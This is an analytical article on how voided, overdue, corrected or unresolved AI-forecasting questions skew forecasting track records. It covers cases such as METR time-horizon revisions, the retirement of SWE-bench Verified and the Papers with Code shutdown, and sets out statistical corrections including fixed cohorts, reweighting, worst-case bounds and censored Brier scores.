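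METR first published a 50% horizon of about 14.5 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February, then lowered it to 11 hours and 59 minutes two weeks later. The revision did not affect Manifold's *Best AI time horizon by February 2026, per METR?*, because both figures belong in its bucket for 8 to 16 hours. But Manifold's market with 18 thresholds allows the creator to resolve each one as soon as a model passes it. The creator could have resolved "more than 12 hours" to Yes based on the first estimate, although the revised one was a minute short. Mythos Preview passed the threshold anyway in May, but a similar market with an earlier deadline could have ended with the wrong answer.

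Metaculus can re-resolve a question if the original resolution was wrong given the information available at the time. It's debatable whether a correction like METR's qualifies. In February, 14.5 hours was the right answer to a question about what METR would report but the wrong answer to one about what the model could do, even though nobody outside METR was likely to know that.

In January, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) had also expanded the task set from 170 to 228 and more than doubled the number of tasks that take at least eight hours. GPT-5's horizon rose 56%, from 2 hours 17 minutes to 3 hours 34 minutes, although the model had not changed. METR attributes such changes mainly to the new tasks and to random variation between runs.

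This complicates the August 2026 market, whose creator had translated its buckets into doubling times. Reaching 12 hours by the end of August would require doubling every 5.3 months from GPT-5's original figure, but only every 7.3 months from the January figure. A trader could therefore correctly predict how fast models would improve and still choose the wrong bucket. The rules of Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?* allow an updated set of tasks if it is a clear successor of comparable difficulty at each task length, but someone still has to judge whether it is comparable.

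Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) presents a corrected version of FrontierMath, published on 12 June, that addressed errors in 42% of all the benchmark's problems. The hardest tier now has 43 problems instead of 50. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on that tier and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved. About three months after the correction, Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

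Errors in a benchmark can put a ceiling on its scores. Suppose the official answers to 5 of 50 problems are wrong. A model that solves everything correctly then scores 90%, and a question about whether any model will reach 95% can hardly resolve Yes until the answers are corrected. The people in AI Digest's 2025 survey who were almost exactly right about FrontierMath had forecast scores on the uncorrected problems. If a question was still open in June 2026, its resolver would have to decide which version counted, unless the criteria already specified one.

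### When the source is withdrawn

SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems, was a standard measure of coding ability until OpenAI abandoned it on 23 February 2026. OpenAI found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, and that at least 59.4% of the 138 problems it audited had tests that reject correct solutions (The Decoder, *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*).

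About 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set, are flawed. A programmer who solved everything correctly could score as low as 84%. But a model that has memorised the accepted solutions might pass the flawed tests and score higher. Memorisation could therefore matter more than skill for a question about whether any model will reach 90%.

Other developers can still report SWE-bench scores, but a question that relies on OpenAI's figure may get no further data. Manifold's *Sudden jump in AI long-horizon capabilities (1-4 hr version)* didn't depend on one test. The question was whether AI would take less than a year to go from completing the majority of 15-to-60-minute tasks to completing the majority of one-to-four-hour tasks. Reports from OpenAI, METR or other large AI organisations could settle it, even if they didn't use SWE-bench or METR's existing tasks. The creator would also accept third-party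 results if more than 90% confident in them, and promised not to bet. The market resolved Yes. The flexible criteria made the question easy to resolve but gave the creator a lot of discretion.

Older questions often relied on Papers with Code, a website that listed the best published score on each benchmark. Meta shut it down in July 2025, and its leaderboards are gone, according to Codesota's *Papers with Code, retired* (2026), which promotes its own site as a successor. The old address now leads to a list of popular papers on the AI platform Hugging Face. Some questions in Open Philanthropy's AI tournament ran for more than six years. Any of these that relied on the leaderboards and were due to resolve after the shutdown needed another source.

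The leaderboards could mislead forecasters even while they existed. One tournament question about a language-modelling benchmark counted only models trained in a certain way, but Papers with Code also listed models that didn't qualify. Another asked what the best score would be in June 2021 on Cityscapes, a test of labelling street scenes. Throughout the forecasting period, the crowd's median forecast was below the score already listed on Papers with Code. The result was at the 96th percentile of the crowd's forecast and counted as surprisingly fast progress, although the crowd may just have used a different list.

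None of the possible replacements for Papers with Code works quite like the original. According to Coursera's *Papers with Code*, any researcher could submit results to the old site, while Hugging Face's leaderboards focus on running deployed models through reproducible tests. In *Reviving Papers with Code*, Hugging Face engineer nielz_r describes using AI agents to rebuild the leaderboards from papers at a new address. He started with prominent papers that he knew held records, so the rebuilt leaderboards could be missing records from obscure papers.

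### What a replacement source does to a forecast

Under Metaculus's general rule, administrators who judge a source "defunct, obsolete, or inadequate" try to replace it with a "functional equivalent". Question writers can override this rule by saying that the question becomes ambiguous if the source disappears, or that it tracks only this source's publications. Since "inadequate" can describe a source that still exists, Metaculus could in principle replace a flawed leaderboard before the leaderboard shuts down.

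The rule keeps questions in the track record, but it changes what forecasters have to predict. Let $s$ be the probability that the original source survives. The best forecast is then

$$s \times P(\text{Yes on the original}) + (1-s) \times P(\text{Yes on the replacement})$$

Suppose a question's original source has an 80% chance of surviving. The probability of Yes is 60% if it survives and 30% if administrators replace it with a stricter source, so the best forecast is 54%. If the question instead resolved as ambiguous whenever the source disappeared, the best forecast would be 60%. A reader might mistake the gap between these forecasts for a disagreement about AI, when only the rules differ. The 30% is also hard to estimate in advance because forecasters don't know which replacement the administrators would choose.

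For continuous questions, the replacement also needs a comparable scale. A new set of tasks that gave every model a 50% longer time horizon would still rank the models correctly, but it would invalidate a forecast stated in hours. To prevent this, Manifold's *Will METR's "50%-task-completion time horizon" SotA double in under 7 months?* accepts a successor organisation only if its methodology is "demonstrably equivalent".

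### Two valid scores on the same day

A source can also publish more than one score for the same model on the same benchmark. ARC-AGI-3 tests models on unfamiliar interactive puzzles that people can solve. The ARC Prize Foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra got two scores on 3 September 2026, 62.7% and 99.9%. The difference came from the harness, the software that presents the puzzles to the model and carries out its moves. The higher score came from a harness with features OpenAI designed to help the model manage its working memory. The foundation treats the lower score, from its standard harness, as the one to compare with other models' scores.

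A question that asked whether any model would score at least 90% on ARC-AGI-3 before 2027, without specifying the harness, would resolve yes with one harness and no with the other. If the crowd had said 20%, its Brier score would be 0.64 in the first case and 0.04 in the second. Any threshold between the two scores, which are more than a third of the scale apart, has the same problem. But both scores were far above the best score at the test's release in March, about 0.5%, so voiding the question because of a dispute over the exact score would remove an example of rapid progress from the track record.

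Prediction markets on which company has the "best" AI model involve a similar choice. Orrery's *Will SpaceXAI have the best AI model at the end of August* uses the text leaderboard without "style control" from Arena, a site that ranks models by people's votes. Style control adjusts the votes for factors such as an answer's length and formatting, so the rankings with and without it can have different leaders. Naming one ranking prevents a dispute, but a trader who reads only the title may not realise that the choice of ranking can change the outcome.

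METR's results can also be read in more than one way. A trader on Manifold's *Will the METR long-horizons have a >6 month doubling time* had to ask the creator whether the 50% or the 80% horizon counted. When METR left out the publicly available tasks, which it considers a reasonable way to do the analysis, the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. In the February market, that would have moved the result from a bucket priced at 92% to one priced at 0.1%.

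The traders' confidence was mostly about which number METR would publish, since METR's estimate of a model's ability is often uncertain by a factor of two in either direction. Better performance can even lower the estimate. When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Without failures on easy tasks, the best-fitting curve was steeper and crossed 50% at a shorter task length.

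### Metaculus's "weakly general AI" question

The longer a question stays open, the more of its parts can age. Metaculus users have been forecasting the arrival of "weakly general" AI since January 2020, and the question can stay open until 2200. An early version, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised, tested*, requires a single system to do four things:

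- It must reliably pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell a machine from a person, of the type that would win the Loebner Prize's silver medal.
- It must score at least 90% on a test of common-sense reasoning about sentences, such as Winogrande.
- It must match the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, a US college admissions exam, with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data.
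- It must learn the 1984 video game Montezuma's Revenge and explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play.

The Loebner Prize no longer exists. According to *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)*, the last contest took place in 2019 in a very different format. The essay considers the Loebner criterion the hardest of the question's four because it is the only one in which people actively try to make the system fail. The question can still be resolved without the prize because it asks for a test "of the type" that would win, which allows an equivalent test.

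Metaculus opened a narrower question, *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI*, on 24 September 2021 and resolved it as ambiguous 33 days later, presumably because there was no longer a prize to award. The median forecast among its five forecasters was July 2031.

It's unclear what would count as an equivalent test. In one short Turing test, judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, and traders on Manifold's *AGI When?* disagreed about whether this was good enough. By December 2024, 791 people had forecast Metaculus' *Will the "silver" Turing Test be passed by 2026?*, and the community prediction was 60%. That prediction would get a Brier score of 0.16 if the answer was Yes and 0.36 if it was No, and the answer could depend on a ruling about what counts as a silver test. A newer Metaculus question, *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial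 Turing test?* (2022), defines its test in more detail.

The SAT criterion is outdated for another reason. In 2020, a developer could plausibly keep almost all SAT exams out of a model's training data. Training data drawn from much of the public web probably includes more than ten of these exams, and outsiders usually can't check.

In Open Philanthropy's tournament, the best Montezuma's Revenge score by a model without special knowledge of the game was 43,791 in both January 2022 and February 2023. The crowd's median forecast for the second date was about 1.5 million. The unchanged score is more likely to mean that researchers had lost interest in the game than that AI had stopped improving. A trader on Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* bet No because of Montezuma's Revenge and the requirement for a single system.

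When that market opened, the Metaculus crowd expected weakly general AI on 18 October 2025. By late October 2025, its estimate was 17 October 2027 (Anthony, 2020, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested*). In July 2026 it was 23 August 2028, according to Metaculus's list of AGI questions. The estimate had moved back ten months in about nine months, while AI was improving quickly on other tests. Forecasters may have decided that the remaining abilities are harder than they thought, or that nobody will bother to run an old video game and a defunct contest on a modern system. We can't tell which from the date alone.

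The question's author and two AI experts he chooses settle disputes by majority vote, and a credible statement from a developer can also be enough to resolve the question. But if each of the four tests independently had a 90% chance of being tried on a capable system, all four would be tried only 66% of the time. If the question resolves late for that reason, the track record will make the crowd look too optimistic about AI, when in fact it overestimated people's interest in old tests.

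### Which surprises go unscored

The direction of the bias depends on whether the question resolves before the benchmark fails. Suppose 100 pairs of questions concern tests like METR's, which can't measure time horizons above 16 hours. One question in each pair is whether any model's horizon will exceed 12 hours during the year, and the other is whether the best horizon at the end of the year will exceed 32 hours. Progress is slow for 50 pairs, moderate for 30 and fast for 20.

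Suppose also that a fifth of the tests in the slow and moderate cases close late in the year for unrelated reasons, as Papers with Code did. In the fast cases, 80% of the tests can no longer give a usable number by then. Models that pass 12 hours do so before any of this happens. These questions get scores:

| Progress (best horizon at the end of the year) | Cases | "Above 12 hours at some point?" | "Above 32 hours at the end?" |
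|---|---|---|---|
| Slow (6 hours) | 50 | 40 No | 40 No |
| Moderate (14 hours) | 30 | 30 Yes | 24 No |
| Fast (40 hours) | 20 | 20 Yes | 4 Yes |
| True share of Yes | | 50% | 20% |
| Share of Yes among scored questions | | 56% | 6% |

A calibrated crowd would forecast 50% on the first kind of question and seem to underestimate progress slightly. It would forecast 20% on the second kind and seem to overestimate progress badly. Its Brier score on the second kind would nevertheless improve from 0.16 to 0.075, because most of the cases of surprisingly fast progress are missing. An analyst who combined the two kinds could get almost any result by changing the proportion of each.

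A benchmark can hide fast progress even when every question gets a score. If the crowd expects 90% on a mathematics test, its forecast can be too low by at most 10 percentage points but too high by as much as 90. Models that barely reach 100% get the same result as models that could solve much harder problems. Where a test was close to its maximum, the crowd in Open Philanthropy's tournament may therefore have underestimated progress by more than the scores show, though a mismatch between sources can also create an apparent underestimate, as with Cityscapes.

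## How to correct a track record for missing questions

An analyst can choose the sample of questions more carefully, adjust the average score, or work out how much the missing questions could change it. All of these corrections require an assumption about the unscored questions. People who write and resolve questions can also prevent some of the gaps.

### Fixed cohorts

The simplest correction is to pick a cutoff date, take every question whose original scheduled resolution date falls on or before it, and account for all of them. This adds a count of the missing questions to the date filter that Lehmann proposed. A made-up platform with 300 AI questions might report these figures:

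| Term of question | Written | Due by the cutoff | Scored | Void | Overdue | Not yet due |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1 year | 160 | 140 | 122 | 10 | 8 | 20 |
| 1–5 years | 90 | 35 | 26 | 5 | 4 | 55 |
| Over 5 years | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Total | 300 | 175 | 148 | 15 | 12 | 125 |

Suppose nine of the 125 questions in the last column have already resolved Yes. The analyst leaves them out, which removes the surprisingly-early bias. Readers can also see that 27 of the 175 questions that came due, or 15%, have no score.

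Questions of up to a year still make up 82% of the cohort's scored questions, compared with 53% of those written, and the longest questions are missing from the scores. Reporting a separate score for each term at least stops readers from applying the one-year score to ten-year questions. An analyst can also group questions by both term and opening year, then compare all the one-year questions opened in 2023 with all those opened in 2024, so that the platform's growth can't affect the comparison.

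### Reweighting

If some kinds of question are less likely to get a score, an analyst can give more weight to the ones that did. Let $\pi_i$ be the chance that question $i$ gets a score, and $L_i$ its loss. The corrected average over the scored questions is

$$\hat{L} = \frac{\sum_i L_i/\pi_i}{\sum_i 1/\pi_i}$$

Suppose a platform has 100 short questions with an average loss of 0.15 and 100 long ones with an average loss of 0.25. Each short question has an 80% chance of being scored, and each long one has a 20% chance. The record then contains 80 short questions and 20 long ones, and its raw average loss is 0.17. Reweighting counts each scored short question 1.25 times and each scored long one five times, which gives the correct average of 0.20.

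The correction makes the result noisier. With these weights, the 100 scored questions give about as precise an estimate as 64 equally weighted ones. If the long questions had only a 1% chance of being scored, each scored one would count as 100 questions.

Reweighting also assumes that scored questions are like unscored questions of the same kind. This is false for long questions on a young platform. In the earlier example of 100 ten-year questions, the seven or so with scores after two years had all resolved Yes. Giving each a weight of 14 would make them represent all 100 questions, but the estimated loss would be 0.49 instead of the correct 0.21. No weighting can correct this error, because the questions heading for No had no chance of being scored by then.

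Voiding questions at a rate that depends on their outcome causes a similar failure. Suppose again that every question has a 30% chance of Yes, and that the platform voids 10% of the Yeses and half of the Noes. An analyst who knows only that 62% of the questions were scored would weight them all equally, and an honest crowd's average score would stay at 0.264. Dividing the weight of each Yes by 0.9 and of each No by 0.5 would restore the correct 0.21. But to estimate those two rates, the analyst has to know how the void questions would have turned out.

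Overdue questions are easier to handle because their answers usually exist. An analyst with 40 of them could look up a random ten and count each one four times. At the pace of the expert in the study by Bosse and colleagues, looking up ten would take about two hours, compared with about nine for all 40.

### Worst-case bounds

Even if the reason questions are missing is unknown, an analyst can calculate the best and worst averages possible with them included. In its 2023 review, Metaculus reported an average Brier score of 0.207 over 64 binary AI questions, so the scores add up to about 13.25. Suppose it had also annulled six more, which would be close to its historical rate. The average over all 70 would be 13.25/70, or 0.189, if the crowd had scored a perfect 0 on each of those six, and 19.25/70, or 0.275, if it had scored 1, the worst possible, on each.

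The upper bound is worse than the 0.25 a forecaster would get by always saying 50%. Four annulled questions are enough to make a score worse than 0.25 possible. With three, the worst case would be 0.243.

These bounds are wider than they need to be, because they ignore what the crowd had forecast. A forecast of $q$ can only have a loss of $q^2$ or $(1-q)^2$. The forecasts standing on the six void questions therefore narrow the range, and by how much depends on how confident they were:

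| Forecasts on the six void questions | Lowest average | Highest average |
|---|---|---|
| Not known | 0.189 | 0.275 |
| 95% on each | 0.189 | 0.267 |
| 10%, 20%, 30%, 40%, 60% and 80% | 0.196 | 0.236 |
| 50% on each | 0.211 | 0.211 |

With the mixed forecasts in the third row, the crowd beats a constant forecast of 50% over the 70 questions, whatever the six answers were. Confident forecasts hardly narrow the bounds, so annulling a question obscures a track record more if the crowd said 95% than if it said 50%.

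The further assumption that the crowd was calibrated on the void questions would give a single figure of 0.205 in the third row, but calibration is usually what the analyst is trying to test. The forecasts may also be unreliable if people saw the annulment coming.

The bounds account for missing questions but not for sampling error. The standard error on a set of this size is roughly 0.02, so a worst case of 0.236 is less than one standard error from 0.25.

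### Scoring questions that are still open

A question that has been open for five years without the event happening provides some evidence about the crowd's forecast. Medical statisticians have the same kind of incomplete information when a study ends while some patients are still alive. They know only that those patients survived at least until the study ended, and call such observations censored. Survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long things take to happen, provides methods for handling them.

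Graf and colleagues (1999), in *Assessment and comparison of prognostic classification schemes for survival data*, developed a Brier score for censored data and illustrated it with a breast cancer study. For a date question, let $F_i(t)$ be the crowd's probability that event $i$ happens within $t$ years of the question's opening. Let $T_i$ be the time the event takes, $C_i$ the time for which the analyst can follow the question, and $G(t)$ the share of questions that the analyst can follow for longer than $t$. The score is

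$$\mathrm{BS}(t) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\frac{(1-F_i(t))^2\,\mathbf{1}\{T_i \le t,\ T_i \le C_i\}}{G(T_i)} + \frac{F_i(t)^2\,\mathbf{1}\{T_i > t,\ C_i > t\}}{G(t)}\right]$$

The left-hand term covers events that happened within $t$ years, and the right-hand term covers questions that were still open after $t$ years. A question that is still open and less than $t$ years old appears in neither term, so similar questions with a longer history get extra weight to represent it.

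For example, suppose 100 date questions opened eight years ago and another 100 opened two years ago. Each event has a 10% chance of happening within two years of its question opening and a 30% chance within five. The crowd knows this and forecasts a 30% chance within five years.

| What the analyst has seen | Older questions | Newer questions | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event in the first two years | 10 | 10 | 1 |
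| Event in years three to five | 20 | – | 2 |
| No event within five years | 70 | – | 2 |
| No event yet after two years | – | 90 | 0 |

An analyst who scored the 110 questions with a known answer without weights would count 40 Yeses and 70 Noes and give the calibrated crowd a score of 0.235. With the weights, the Yeses count as 60 and the Noes as 140, and the crowd gets the correct score of 0.21. The weight is 2 after the second year because the analyst can follow only half of the questions for that long.

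The method assumes that the older and newer questions are alike. If questions on some subjects can be followed for longer than questions on others, a single set of weights can favour the wrong forecast. *Survival Regression with Proper Scoring Rules and Monotonic Neural Networks* (2021) gives an example in which an inaccurate forecast beats the true distribution when scored this way, and *When Are Scoring Rules Proper?* (2022) describes the problem as general. On a forecasting platform, the older AI questions might be about robots and the newer ones about language models. If 30% of the newer events happened within two years and 60% were going to happen within five, the weighted share of Yeses would be 36% instead of the true 45%.

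Putting each question's exact age into the weights makes the problem worse, as Kvamme and Borgan (2019) show in *The Brier Score under Administrative Censoring*. The newer questions then have no chance of a five-year follow-up, and the formula drops the 90 that are still open. The crowd's score goes back to 0.235. Only Yeses now count among the newer questions, so the five-year forecast that scores best for them is 100%.

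Kvamme and Borgan noticed the problem in data on customers of KKBox, a music streaming service, whom they could follow only until 29 January 2017. One of their two prediction methods ignored every customer whose record was too short, so it overestimated how many people cancel. But under the usual weights, it scored better at long time spans than the other method, which handled those customers properly. In a simulation where they knew the truth, a biased method even got better weighted scores than the true probabilities.

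Their alternative is to score only those cases that one could have followed for the full $t$ years, whether or not the event happened sooner:

$$\mathrm{BS}_A(t) = \frac{1}{n(t)}\sum_{i:\,C_i \ge t}\left(F_i(t) - \mathbf{1}\{T_i \le t\}\right)^2$$

Here $n(t)$ is the number of such cases. In the example, the analyst drops all 100 newer questions, including the 10 whose events have already happened, and gets 0.21 from the rest.

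This is also a fixed cohort, but it is defined by a question's age instead of its scheduled date. This helps with AI because many of the most important AI questions ask for a date and can stay open for decades. For example, if the crowd gave Metaculus's question on weakly general AI, which opened in January 2020, a 25% chance of resolving within five years, that part of the forecast could be scored in January 2025. The question was still open then, so the Brier score was 0.0625.

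Lehmann objects that survival analysis isn't quite the right model for forecasting, because patients belong to a population while forecasting questions can concern unrelated events. This objection is serious for the weighted score, which uses old questions to stand in for new ones, but less so for Kvamme and Borgan's version, which compares each forecast with its own event.

Choosing one value of $t$ wastes the rest of the forecast. Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data*, cut off both the forecast and the outcome at the same point and then apply an ordinary proper score. For the CRPS, a question that is still open after $c$ years scores

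$$\int_0^c F(s)^2\,ds$$

and one whose event happened at time $y$, before $c$, scores

$$\int_0^y F(s)^2\,ds + \int_y^c (1-F(s))^2\,ds$$

Take a question that opened five years ago. One crowd spread its probability evenly over the first ten years, and another spread it evenly over the first twenty:

| What has happened | Ten-year crowd | Twenty-year crowd |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.42 | 0.10 |
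| The event came after two years | 1.32 | 2.05 |

Lower scores are better, so the crowd that expects the event later is ahead as long as the event hasn't happened, but it scores worse if the event comes early.

The score remains proper when questions have different cutoffs, provided the weights don't depend on the forecast. In simulations by Jonkers and colleagues, scores that recalculated the weights from each forecast sometimes ranked a wrong forecast above the true one.

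No version of this method can test what a crowd expects after the cutoff. Two crowds that agreed on the first five years get the same score, even if one has a median of 2035 and the other 2090. An analyst could treat an annulled question as if its follow-up had ended on the day it was annulled, but this is valid only if the reason for annulling it had nothing to do with the event. It would be wrong for a question annulled because models had become too good for its benchmark.

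For AI questions, the closest thing to this method is Dillon's 2021 count of how many date questions should have resolved by then. The full method would need the crowd's entire probability distribution for each date question, saved at a fixed time after the question opened.

### Preventing missing scores

Question writers can name a second source in case the first one fails. They can also accept an outside estimate, which is probably why one of the questions about GPT-4's training compute got a score. Writers can also plan for corrections. According to Metaculus, some questions resolve on the initial results, with advance notice that they will re-resolve if the final results differ. This allows quick feedback on elections. A question about a METR time horizon could use the same rule.

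An expert panel, such as a Metaculus Resolution Council, can settle questions for which no source exists. It could also rule on something nobody has tested, such as whether an existing model could explore all of Montezuma's Revenge.

Forecasters then have to allow for mistakes by the panel. Suppose three members vote independently and each is right 90% of the time. The majority is right 97% of the time, so the best forecast for an event with a 30% chance is 31%. If all three rely on the same news report and make the same mistakes, the best forecast is 34%. Both are much closer to the true chance than 44%, the best forecast in the example of uneven annulment. It is hard to say how often real panels are right, and the panel for the weakly general AI question hasn't had to decide it yet.

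When the evidence is mixed, a judge can resolve the question to a probability. The Manifold market *Will pre-2026 AI out-forecast the Metaculus community?* had such a rule. If no AI had succeeded and no negative result had come out in the last quarter of 2025, the market's creator, who promised not to trade, would resolve it to their own probability that one engineer could have built such a system in four months.

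If the judge settles on a probability $r$, an analyst can score a forecast of $q$ as a mixture of a Yes and a No:

$$r(1-q)^2 + (1-r)q^2 = (q-r)^2 + r(1-r)$$

If the crowd forecasts 30% and the judge gives 40%, the crowd's score under this formula is 0.25. The squared difference between the two probabilities is only 0.01, and averaging that figure with ordinary Brier scores would make the crowd look far too good. The crowd gets its best expected score by forecasting the probability it expects the judge to give, which is its honest forecast if the judge is calibrated. The judge should decide without seeing the crowd's forecast, because moving towards it would give the crowd undeserved credit.

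### Drawing questions at random

Drawing a random sample from a defined pool removes the analyst's influence over which questions count. ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute uses to compare AI models with human forecasters, relies partly on this method. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a bank of 6,435 questions. About a third came from forecasting platforms and prediction markets. A program generated the rest from datasets, using templates for questions such as whether the number of protests in Niger will rise by at least 10%. Every two weeks the system draws a new set of 1,000, made up of 500 single questions and 500 that each combine two of them.

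The dataset questions avoid several of the filters. They resolve on fixed dates from 7 days to 10 years ahead, so none can resolve early, and the forecasts at every time range cover the same quantities. If a model skips a dataset question, the system enters a forecast of 50%, which stops developers from picking only the questions that suit their model.

The system draws equal numbers of questions from each source and then spreads them across topics, so a question from Metaculus, which had 722 in the bank, was on average over four times as likely to be drawn as one from a conflict database with 3,220. Unlike the chance that a question is annulled, these chances are part of the design, and an analyst who knows them can correct for them by reweighting.

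Karger and colleagues also filtered the pool by preferring heavily traded markets, using a language model to remove low-quality questions, and dropping questions that had already resolved. Drawing from open questions also favours long ones, because a question that runs for a year is available to be drawn for twelve times as long as one that runs for a month.

Questions drawn at random can still go unresolved. In July 2024, 39 superforecasters answered a set of 200 questions, 90 of them from markets. Dominus (2026) reports in *The Copier Line* that only 57 of the 90 had resolved by August 2026. The superforecasters' Brier score on those 57 was 0.083. With the other 33 unresolved, the worst-case bounds on the score for all 90 run from 0.053 to 0.419, too wide to be useful.

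Karger and colleagues originally scored forecasts on unresolved market questions against the platform's crowd forecast from the day before. They argued that crowd forecasts tend to get closer to the truth as the resolution date approaches. This method keeps every question in the sample, but until a question resolves, a model that agrees with the crowd scores well whether or not the crowd is right.

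Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* points out that ForecastBench also has the weakness of comparing people and models that answered different questions. Good Judgment sells forecasts by superforecasters, so it has an interest in the result. For market questions, the benchmark adjusts a forecaster's Brier score by subtracting the market price's score on the same questions. The price scored 0.1003 on the 57 questions the superforecasters answered, and subtracting this gives them an adjusted score of −0.0173. This removes much of the effect of difficulty, as long as a forecaster's advantage over the market is about the same on easy and hard questions.

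Dominus found that the average forecaster did best against the market where the price was near 50%. But reweighting the superforecasters' questions to match the full pool changed their adjusted score only from −0.0173 to −0.0179, so the mix of questions hardly mattered in this case.

The published figures moved much more. ForecastBench uses the average difficulty of all market questions so far to convert adjusted scores to an index, on which higher is better. Between April and August 2026, the superforecasters' index fell from 80.3 to 75.6, although they had made no new forecasts. It fell because the pool had become harder for the market, which changed the conversion.

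The biggest limitation for AI questions is that a random sample represents only the pool it was drawn from. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) criticizes ForecastBench for including questions on chess players' ratings, and Metaculus's series for bots for including questions on podcast rankings. Someone interested in AI would first have to build a pool of AI questions, and would face all the difficulties of deciding which questions to write.

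Such a pool could still save much work. Suppose an organisation lists 400 questions about AI in the coming year, collects forecasts on all of them, and draws 50 at random to resolve. It could then pay for surveys or expert panels to resolve the hard ones. If the forecasts were all near 30%, the average score on the 50 would estimate the average for the full list with a standard error of about 0.026. That isn't very precise, but the estimate would cover questions that a moderator with 15 minutes to spare would have rejected.

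### What to disclose

Small choices can change a published score a lot. One reader of *Exploring Metaculus community predictions* tried to reproduce the post's site-wide Brier score of 0.126 and got 0.092 from the same Metaculus page. The difference probably comes from the timing of the forecasts. In Grilo's analysis, the community prediction's Brier score averaged 0.127 over the questions' lifetimes and 0.092 at resolution.

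A Metaculus report on one of its bot tournaments shows that a proper account of missing questions can be short. Professional forecasters predicted 96 questions, and another 4 were annulled. Matching problems removed 3 of the 96, leaving 93 for the comparison with bots. The 2023 review of AI questions gives the number of scored questions and the labels used to select them, but not the number of void or overdue ones.

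Anyone who publishes a track record on AI questions should include:

- the rule that selected the questions, a list of them, and the date of the data
- how many were scored, ambiguous, annulled, overdue and not yet due, broken down by term
- the original scheduled date of each question, and any later change to its date, source or criteria
- which aggregate forecast was scored, and at what point in the question's life
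- the forecasts standing on void and overdue questions, so that readers can calculate bounds
- the score that a perfectly calibrated crowd would have expected with the same forecasts
- for date questions, how many events the crowd expected by now and how many have happened
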